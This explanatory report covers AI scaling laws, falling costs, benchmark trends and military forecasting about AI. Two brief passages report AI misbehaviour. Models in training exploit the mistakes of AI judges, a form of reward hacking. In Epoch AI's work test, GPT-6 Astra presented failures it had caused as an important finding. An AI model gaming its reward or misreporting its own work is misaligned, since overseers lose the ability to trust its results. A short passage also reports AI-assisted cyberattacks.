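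Slow checks are as much of an obstacle as missing records. DeepSeek's training needed 5.3 million checked answers. A laboratory that tested 1,000 answers a day would take more than 14 years to match that. Accurate simulations can speed up checking where they exist. *From AGI to ASI* names them as one reason a lack of data might slow progress without stopping it, but leaves open which will happen. It also lists as an open problem how to score general ability beyond the human level, where people can no longer judge the answers reliably.

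Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but models in training learn to exploit its mistakes. DeepSeek therefore avoided AI judges when it trained its model to reason. For general tasks such as writing, it trained a judge on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used preference-based scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because training on them for longer risked raising the scores without improving the answers.

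A direct test of whether data limit AI progress would be to train two large models with the same compute, one on new human text and the other on synthetic data and a smaller amount of human text, and compare them on tasks that a computer can't check. Only a few companies could afford this at the frontier, and they rarely publish such results. Without such a test, a widening gap between progress in mathematics or programming and progress in other fields would suggest that data had become a limit, as would a shift in spending from compute to data. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, the leading developers spent far more on compute than on data, and it expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

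## Whether more inputs still buy more ability

Money, chips, electricity and data matter only if developers can turn them into better models. Developers can do this by training larger models on more text, letting models reason for longer before answering, or using more reinforcement learning. Each method has diminishing returns, but measured ability has been rising faster than before.

### What ten times the compute does to error

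The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

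Total training compute C is roughly 6ND. If a developer divides compute between a larger model and more data in the best way, both terms shrink at the same rate, and

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The left side is the reducible error, the part that better training can remove. The published exponents give a power of −0.154, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 30% (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published values did not fit the study's own data well. Their corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, raise the cut in reducible error to 34%. Halving that error takes about 90 times the compute with the original exponents and 50 times with the corrected ones. If compute grows 5x a year, that takes two and a half to three years.

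The total error falls by a much smaller proportion than the reducible part. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the original formula gives an error of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 1.86. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%, and even a perfect model would reach only 18.5%.

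Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, reached a bleaker conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He used an older law from OpenAI to calculate that halving the error takes about a million times the compute. That law has no E, so it includes the unpredictability of human writing in the error that a model could remove.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models offer a rough check on the Chinchilla law, because Meta trained all three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens. Under the law, going from 70 to 405 billion weights should reduce error about two fifths as much as going from 8 to 70 billion. Epoch AI scores the three models at 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, so the second step added about a third as many points as the first. This fits the predicted pattern, although the margins of error for the two larger models overlap.

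### Why a small gain in accuracy can matter a lot or hardly at all

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, but whether the text is correct depends on a few of them, such as a digit in a calculation. A model can learn to get those few tokens right while its average error hardly changes. Its average error can also fall because it has become better at predicting turns of phrase, which doesn't make it more useful to a programmer.

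The length of a task matters too. Suppose a model fails at 1% of the steps in a task and cannot recover from a failure. The table shows what happens if the failure rate falls by 30%, to 0.7%.

| Steps in the task | Success at 1% failure per step | Success at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3% |

The longest task that the model completes half the time grows from 69 steps to 99, or 43%. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon, a similar measure, grew about 5.5-fold in the time it takes training compute to grow tenfold. If failure rates followed the scaling law, larger training runs would explain only about a fifth of the horizon's doublings. The rest must have other causes, such as reinforcement learning or agents that notice and correct their own mistakes.

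Test scores also distort measurements of progress, because the same underlying improvement raises a score by different amounts depending on where it starts. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute rises exponentially. An increase in compute that lifts one score from 50% to 73% would lift another from 2% to only 5%, and a third from 95% to 98%.

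### Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's models show how much these two methods can add. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chatbot V3. V3 scores 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and R1 scores 139.7, a difference slightly larger than the average yearly gain for models without reasoning.

R1 also writes much longer answers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of extra reasoning. Ord tried to separate them in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1. Scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, whether it was spent on reinforcement learning or on longer reasoning. But reinforcement learning needed about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching the effect of reasoning ten times as long would take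 about a hundred times as much reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning gives a model little information, as Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Marking a 4,000-token answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of feedback, whereas training on existing text corrects the model at every token. Longer tasks provide even less feedback per token. Scoring intermediate steps helps, but developers then need a reliable way to judge those steps.

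Reinforcement learning was also unusually cheap to expand at first. A developer that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can do ten times as much by raising the total budget 9%, but one that spends half would need 5.5 times the budget. When xAI released Grok 4, it indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as the first stage of training. A developer in that position can no longer expand reinforcement learning much faster than its total compute.

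Ord is also concerned about who pays for progress. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making them reason for longer. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but somebody has to pay for inference each time the model is used. If progress comes mostly from inference, better AI will stay expensive to use.

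Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied with data from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and argued that the burden is temporary, because the cost of reaching any given score falls 5–10x a year. Newer models can also do better in less time. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The comparison covers time rather than cost, and OpenAI was testing its own product, but it shows that gains don't come only from longer reasoning.

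### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach and colleagues separated cheaper AI from higher spending by calculating what it costs to run a model on an entire benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price that providers charged, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They did this for science questions at doctoral level (GPQA-Diamond), contest mathematics and software repairs, and then fitted the equation

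log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

Here the score is rescaled to straighten the S-shaped curve, and β₂ measures how fast the price of a fixed score changes. Among the models that offered the best value, that price fell by a factor of 5–10 a year. The software estimate is the least certain because it rests on 21 data points, compared with 138 for science.

Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9x to 900x a year, but it measured the price per token, which makes reasoning models look cheaper than they are because they use so many more tokens. A newer study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found a fall of about 13x a year over three years, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a faster fall than for any other technology they compared, including DNA sequencing and lithium batteries.

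Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on these tests rose 3x to 18x a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Suppose running the best model on a test costs $1. A year later, another model would reach the same score for 10 to 20 cents, while the new best model would cost $3 to $18. Both Denain and Ord are therefore right, Denain about any fixed level of ability and Ord about the best models available.

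Higher spending also accounts for part of the apparent progress. On the science questions, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and software, perhaps because reinforcement learning can improve a model without directly making it more expensive to run. That counts against Ord's claim that reinforcement learning works mainly by lengthening the model's reasoning.

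These results are only correlations. If developers use their best new methods in their most expensive models first, holding cost constant also removes some real technical progress from the estimate. The half of the improvement in science that is associated with higher spending may therefore be partly due to better methods.

### How much better methods depend on scale

Better algorithms were the largest cause of falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues measured their contribution using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps their prices close to costs. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about 3x a year to algorithms. The price of achieving high scores fell much faster than the price of achieving low ones. On the science questions, it fell 31x a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7x in the lowest.

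This figure measures the efficiency of running models. A widely used estimate for training is that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times each year. The estimate assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), partly by the same researchers, disputes that assumption. In tests on small models, the main innovations of the period accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Untested innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute.

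The effect follows from the exponents. If the reducible error falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, and both start equal at one unit of compute, then

efficiency gain = C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20% larger than a, the new method saves no compute at one unit, but it is 6.3 times as efficient at 10,000 units. A developer that never trained a larger model would not notice the difference.

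Gains for small models therefore came to less than 100-fold over 11 years, or about 1.5x a year. If algorithms improve at that rate without more compute, a compute slowdown would slow progress more than the usual calculation implies. If compute grew only 1.4x a year, effective compute would take about three years to grow tenfold, instead of the 22 months given by the usual calculation.

The recent fall in prices is evidence against this. Language models already used transformers in 2024 and 2025, yet better algorithms still cut the cost of reaching a fixed score by a factor of three each year. Part of that drop may come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Developers still have to train the large model first, so these savings may also depend on scale.

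### What the scores show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Since no single test is useful for long, the index estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The basic formula is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model with θ equal to b should score 50%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

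Frontier scores have been rising 14 points a year, or about 20 points in the 17 months that training compute takes to grow tenfold. Models without reasoning gained about 8.5 points in that time. Compute is only one of several causes, but on this measure developers have been getting more than twice as much improvement for each tenfold increase in compute as they did with models without reasoning.

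Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The trend since o1-mini, the first reasoning model on the list, would have put the score at about 167, so the new model was roughly six months early. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that this is "just one data point". Scores also change as new results come in. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November its score had risen to 169, a change equal to more than two months of progress at the frontier.

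METR's time horizon has risen at a similarly uneven pace. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every four to seven months. Since 2023, the doubling time has been close to four months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 16-fold in the time training compute takes to grow tenfold.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checking how well each predicted the rest. The Epoch index, METR's horizon and a mathematics index all showed clear acceleration. Two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data could not show whether progress had settled at a faster rate or was still speeding up.

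Progress did not accelerate on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working code for unusual problems without outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain the result. However, only about a year of earlier data was available for comparison. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers.

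FrontierMath's hardest tier shows how fast progress can be in those fields. When Epoch AI launched the tier, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI revised the problems in between, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but a revision cannot explain a difference that large. Progress has been as fast in some other fields with clear rules. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

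### Work that models still get wrong

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

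The models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

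Epoch AI repeated the test in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the models met the employee standard, although Fable and Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch index.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks partly explains this result. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers drop each task that AI learns to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that no model can do. The test is therefore better evidence of what AI still cannot do than of how much office work it can do.

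The Remote Labor Index tracks progress at paid work more clearly by measuring how often an AI agent completes a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, to a standard a client would accept. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the rise came from better software around the models.

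That order differs from the one on the Epoch index, where GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8, though the gap is within the margin of error. Still, a general index is clearly a rough guide to paid work. Claude Fable 5 scores less than 5 points above Claude Opus 4.8, equal to about four months of progress, but completed nearly twice as many projects.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. Test designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests. Many benchmarks also compare new models with older ones rather than with people. Benchmarks usually provide a complete question and everything needed to answer it, while real work requires someone to find out what the client wants, choose the right information and notice when a result makes no sense.

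Some tests also have defects. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it judged three to be flawed, verified one, and did not have enough information to assess the other four.

AI's remaining weaknesses are becoming harder to test for. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are no longer due to simple errors or invented facts.

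AI may also be unable to complete work that has to meet every requirement until it can meet each one almost every time. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model's success on each is independent of the others. A model that meets each requirement 65% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement, it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 97%, it does so 74% of the time. Until models are reliable enough, a person has to check and correct most of the work, which can remove much of the benefit. Benchmark scores may therefore improve steadily for years with little effect on a job, and then AI may take over much of that job in a short time.

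## How security analysts turn these trends into military forecasts

A forecast that AI will give one side a military advantage depends on four steps. AI progress must continue, and the new abilities must include something armed forces need, such as spotting a camouflaged tank. Armed forces must then put those abilities to use, and the result must favour one side even though its enemies can buy the same technology or find ways to counter it. If an analyst gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the whole forecast has only a 41% chance of coming true.

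Analysts who agree about trends in investment, hardware and data can still disagree about how AI will affect war. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reported that a few analysts expected AI to have minimal effect on combat, while more expected an effect that was at least evolutionary and perhaps revolutionary.

### The 2017 predictions, nine years on

Allen and Chan forecast rapid AI progress from their four drivers, and predicted what AI would do for armies, spies and criminals. Their study is old enough that these predictions can now be tested.

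| Prediction in 2017 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software can automate much of the analysis of satellite images | Probably correct, but the public evidence is thin |
| Weak states and armed groups get cheap long-range precision strike | Largely correct, but AI was not the main cause |
| Skilled hacking becomes largely automated and easy to buy | Partly correct |
| Forgeries become cheap and convincing, and undermine trust | Correct for images, unclear for trust |
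| Human-level general AI is several decades away | Undecided, but probably too cautious |

The prediction about satellite images was the safest, because Allen and Chan thought the machine learning of 2017 could already do much of the work. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report confirms that AI had by then played a part in military operations in Iraq and Syria, though this does not show how much labour the software saved.

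Allen and Chan expected precision strike to spread through commercial technology such as long-range delivery drones. Cheap drones did spread, but they came from arms makers. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle 2026) recounts that Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. Iran is far weaker than the United States, but it is a regional power with its own missile industry, so the strike is less informative about small armed groups. Allen and Chan were right that precision strike would spread, but growth in AI's inputs explains little of it, because cheap long-range drones mostly fly to preset coordinates by satellite navigation, which needs little AI.

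Allen and Chan expected that hacking operations requiring many skilled people would become largely automated and available on the black market. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*.

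But the British agency found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Allen and Chan were thinking of the most skilled operations, which can get past good security. Epoch AI's polls of American adults also showed no rise in cyber incidents. The polls and the warnings can both be right, since people may never notice an attack on their water company.

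The evidence on forged images is clearer. Epoch AI found that people spot recent AI-generated images only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Allen and Chan also predicted that forgeries would weaken trust in institutions, which this test does not measure. A court or newspaper can check where a picture came from as well as how it looks.

Nobody can yet judge whether the prediction about general AI is right. If "several decades" means at least 30 years, the prediction is for 2047 or later. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, 2047 was also the median date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's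 definition is easier to meet than most.

Allen and Chan were better at predicting that things people could already do would become cheaper than at judging how soon AI would gain new abilities. Their successes are also hard to compare with other forecasts because most of their predictions had no deadline. Their prediction of automated hacking would have counted as correct whether it came true in 2022 or 2035, but a government deciding what to build needs to know when to expect it.

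### Compute as a measure of national power

Many defence forecasters extend current trends to a fixed date. O'Hanlon (2022) extrapolated about two decades ahead to estimate where military cyber innovation might stand by 2040, which leaves time for planning. Morgan and Cohen (2020), in *Military Trends and the Future of Warfare*, looked ten to 15 years ahead and treated AI as one of six trends, alongside shrinking American forces and the modernisation of rival armies. A forecaster who follows only AI will probably exaggerate its effect on a war, because the outcome also depends on other factors, such as how many ships each side has.

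A more ambitious version treats AI's inputs as a form of national power. CSET (2021) had argued that major innovations change which resources make a country strong, as the Industrial Revolution did for raw materials and factories. Clancy and Naugle, who work at a University of Maryland security laboratory and at Sandia National Laboratories, apply a similar idea to compute. They propose measuring a country's power in AI by two things:

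- the total speed of its AI chips, in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations per second)
- the number of frontier models it has in the latest generation, in the last three generations and in all generations together

Security analysts track each generation of models by its training compute, training time and dataset size. They also measure AI sovereignty, the share of a country's compute and models that it controls itself. A country that can use 10 zettaFLOPS but controls only 4 would score 0.4 for compute.

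Clancy and Naugle count an H100 as 4 petaFLOPS, or 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 250,000 H100s make one zettaFLOPS. On that basis, the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee has about 4.4 zettaFLOPS and Huawei's Horinger site about 0.3.

But the 4-petaFLOPS figure assumes 8-bit numbers and a technique that lets the chip skip some zeros. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the same chip does about 1 petaFLOPS, so two analysts looking at the same hardware could reach estimates of a country's power that differ fourfold. Peak speed is also a poor measure of how much work a country's AI agents can do, which is what Clancy and Naugle want to know, because the capacity to run agents has recently grown much faster than the chips' peak speed.

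In these analysts' model, growth follows an S-curve, levelling off when a country runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers, though foreign supplies can postpone this. They have drawn the curve's expected shape but not estimated its numbers, so the model cannot yet predict when any country will reach its limit.

Clancy and Naugle also expect countries to attack each other's compute. They cite the Iranian strikes and a later threat against Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates. But Iran's list of targets included Boeing and GE as well as Microsoft and Nvidia, so Iran may have been aiming at American companies rather than computing power.

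OpenAI staff have suggested measures closer to what a government could use. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, propose tracking how many tokens of a given quality a country can produce per second, which would capture gains in memory and software as well as chip speed. They would also track how long a government needs to redirect commercial chips to emergency use. By that measure, a country with huge private data centres could be weaker in a crisis than a rival with fewer chips but closer links between its companies and its army.

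### Four competitions in warfare

Another way to forecast is to assume that AI will become very capable and ask how war would change, which avoids the need to predict when it will do so. Burdette and colleagues at RAND took this approach in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published in January 2026. They examined the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence.

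Their most striking example, in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, is a battle between 300 highly lethal autonomous jets and 950 cheaper drones. The calculation uses a law from the First World War. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an Army War College publication, Frederick Lanchester concluded that machine guns and artillery had made a force twice as large four times as powerful, rather than just twice as powerful as before.

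Suppose there are J jets and D drones, each jet shoots down j drones an hour, and each drone shoots down d jets an hour. Then

jets lost per hour = d × D

drones lost per hour = j × J

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that j × J² − d × D² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger term wins. If a jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, 300 jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950 drones have a strength of 950² = 902,500. The drones win, and about √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 of them are still flying at the end.

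The figure of nine must refer to how fast each jet destroys drones. ScienceBlog also describes it as the number of drones each jet destroys before it is lost, but at that ratio 300 jets could shoot down 2,700 drones and would win easily. In the calculation they shoot down 646, or about two each.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Situation | Winner | Survivors |
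|---|---|---|
| All 950 drones fight at once | Drones | 304 |
| Only 900 drones fight | Neither | 0 |
| The 950 drones arrive in two equal waves | Jets | 200 |
| A jet is 11 times as lethal as a drone | Jets | 89 |
| Aircraft fight only one-on-one duels | Jets | 194 |

The last row uses Lanchester's linear law, under which a force's strength is its lethality times its numbers. The square law applies only if every aircraft can find and shoot at the enemy throughout the battle. The advantage of numbers therefore depends on whether AI can coordinate hundreds of drones while the enemy jams their communications.

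The case for cheap aircraft is stronger when price is taken into account. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At those prices, 950 drones cost as much as about 202 J-20s. For the price of 300 J-20s, a country could buy 1,410 drones, enough under the square law to offset a lethality advantage of up to 22 to 1 (4.7²). For comparison, Germany's Me 262 jet had an advantage of about nine to one over the American P-51D propeller fighter. The RAND analysts suggest this is about as large an advantage as any side can achieve against a sophisticated rival.

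AI makes it cheaper to field large numbers of aircraft because an autonomous aircraft needs no pilot training, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. But armed forces may add expensive features until the price advantage disappears, as the RAND analysts also warn.

This analysis conflicts with the comparison behind Clancy and Naugle's measure. They compare generations of AI models to generations of fighter jets, and expect a small modern fleet to do well against a larger old one. Under the square law, the modern fleet wins only if its lethality advantage exceeds the square of the enemy's numerical advantage. Nobody has shown that competition between AI models follows either the square law or the fighter-jet pattern.

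The RAND analysts expect AI to help forces that are hiding more than those trying to find them. Software could direct decoys, send fake radio traffic and schedule troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. War on the Rocks had earlier called such systems "fog of war machines", which could also plant signs of forgery in genuine signals to make the enemy distrust real data.

Decoys work because even a good detector makes mistakes. Suppose an army hides 10 missile launchers among 990 decoys, and the enemy's software classifies each object correctly 95% of the time. On average, it will flag 9.5 real launchers and 49.5 decoys, so only 16% of the objects it flags are real. At 99% accuracy, half are real. Better AI helps the finder a great deal, unless the hider can afford more or better decoys.

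The RAND analysts also argue that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because approximate answers are often good enough to aim a missile. Their better argument is that even the most intelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

Security analysts expect armies to keep the current compromise on command, in which senior leaders set goals and local units decide how to reach them. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not. AI could change this arrangement only if communications became good enough to share nearly everything, which an enemy would try to prevent.

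Their forecast for cyberwarfare is more hopeful. Attackers currently need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but AI could help programmers remove most flaws before anyone uses the software. In another RAND publication, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) emphasises the danger. Known cyber operations have mostly had small, tactical effects, largely because expert hackers are scarce, and he expects AI to ease that shortage.

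Sulmeyer and the RAND analysts could both be right at different times. Attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while defenders have to repair or replace software that has been running for years. The rise in attacks in autumn 2026 fits Sulmeyer's concern, but it came too early to count against the RAND analysts' longer-term forecast. AI tools that defend a network also give attackers something new to compromise.

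This kind of forecast is still useful if progress takes ten years longer than expected. But it does little to help a government decide when to stop buying expensive crewed aircraft, and critics cannot easily prove it wrong in the meantime. Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary.

### What planners do not know

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, including former officials and generals, and found that none was confident of predicting AI's effects. Retired general Jack Shanahan described leaders torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it sells AI to governments, but Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting dates and focus on what they think developers should find out.

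Their list of uncertainties covers three areas: how AI will change the use of force, which resources will make countries powerful, and how well governments will understand their rivals. In the first area, they most want to know how much AI will speed up military science. Their example is submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which deter an attack because an enemy can't find them. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030, the next decade would bring a century's worth of progress. Sensors in 2040 would be as good as planners had expected them to be in 2130, about 50 years after the last of America's new Columbia-class submarines is due to retire. In 2040, that submarine would not yet have made its first deployment.

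If AI only doubled the pace of research, the sensors of 2040 would match those expected in 2050, and the navy would have far more time to adapt. Pruet and colleagues find no sound way to choose between such estimates of the speedup. They cite two critics who think AI could slow science by making better predictions from wrong theories. They also cite Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry into 25. AI might help researchers find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make better submarine detectors practical, but by February 2026 nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

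Their question about resources is whether a country with ten times as much AI compute as its rival could make discoveries decisively faster. The answer would affect the risk of war as well as the balance of power. If AI's benefits grow gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, it might strike first. In a simplified version, the weaker country attacks when

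chance of a decisive rival advantage × loss it would cause > cost of war

If a war would do 30 units of harm and a decisive disadvantage would do 100, attacking makes sense only when the chance of that disadvantage exceeds 30%. If the attack had only a 50% chance of preventing the disadvantage, the threshold would rise to 60%. In the gradual case, falling behind might do only 10 units of harm, so war would not be justified even if falling behind were certain.

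Smooth improvement in AI can still produce sudden military effects. Pruet and colleagues use the example of traps, moves that look attractive but have bad consequences several steps later. If a supply plan fails at the twelfth step, a system that plans only ten steps ahead will accept it. A small gain in planning, from ten steps to twelve, can therefore determine whether an army falls into the trap.

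In the third area, analysts are mainly concerned with how long governments can keep secrets. AI might infer a cabinet's war plans from officials' behaviour, or rediscover secret technology. Rediscovery can expose a secret without any spying. Britain's signals intelligence agency kept public-key cryptography secret for years, until outside researchers rediscovered it and published it. Faster discovery would especially threaten secrets that governments intend to keep for 50 years or more.

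### Problems with forecasts based on compute

Some forecasters try to predict from compute trends when general AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues criticise this approach in detail, in a report largely drafted by AI models under human direction and checking. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model. It estimates how much computation the human brain does, uses that to estimate how much compute it would take to train a comparable AI system, and projects when developers could afford that much. Its median estimate was about 2050. Analysts who put newer trends into such models get central estimates around 2030.

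Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has demonstrated that matching it would produce general intelligence. How long an underestimate would delay general AI depends on how fast compute grows. If the true requirement is 1,000 times the estimate, general AI would arrive 4.3 years later than forecast when compute grows 5x a year, but more than 20 years later when it grows 1.4x. Forecasters who expect general AI shortly after the current boom therefore rely on uncertain assumptions about both the compute required and its rate of growth.

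Pruet and colleagues also cite an economic forecast with a similar problem. In Epoch AI's model, AI would double the world's output in three years if training general AI took only 2,500 times as much compute as the largest training run to date. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that would be about 1.25 × 10³⁰ FLOP, six times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

Sarma and colleagues also object that single teams or individuals build most of these models, and that nobody has systematically reproduced the models' results. Forecasters have no track record of predicting general AI, because it has not arrived. Asking experts directly does not solve the problem, since an analysis of 95 past predictions found experts' dates indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The median date in the 2023 survey also depended on the question. It was 2047 for machines that outperform people at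 every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to check. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. One result cannot prove that the first group forecasts better in general, but enough such results would show which group's judgement to trust.

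Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and investment as highly robust signals, scaling laws as moderately robust, and specific dates and economic effects as weak. These ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts outcomes. Military analysts start from the strongest signals, but they must also predict adoption and enemy behaviour, which is at least as hard as predicting economic effects.

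Security analysts are also encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters see the same new models and, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, many share social networks and incentives.

These analysts advise treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could also decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing, without help, a software project that takes several weeks.

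Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet. A military forecast could be more dangerous. If a government believed its rival would soon gain a decisive advantage from AI, it would have a reason to attack first, even if the forecast was wrong.

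## Whether advances in general AI reach armed forces

A country can develop the world's best AI models and still have an army that barely uses them. Trends in investment, chips and data are a poor guide to how long a new AI ability takes to reach military units, or how much it changes what those units can do.

### Dual-use technology and slow organisations

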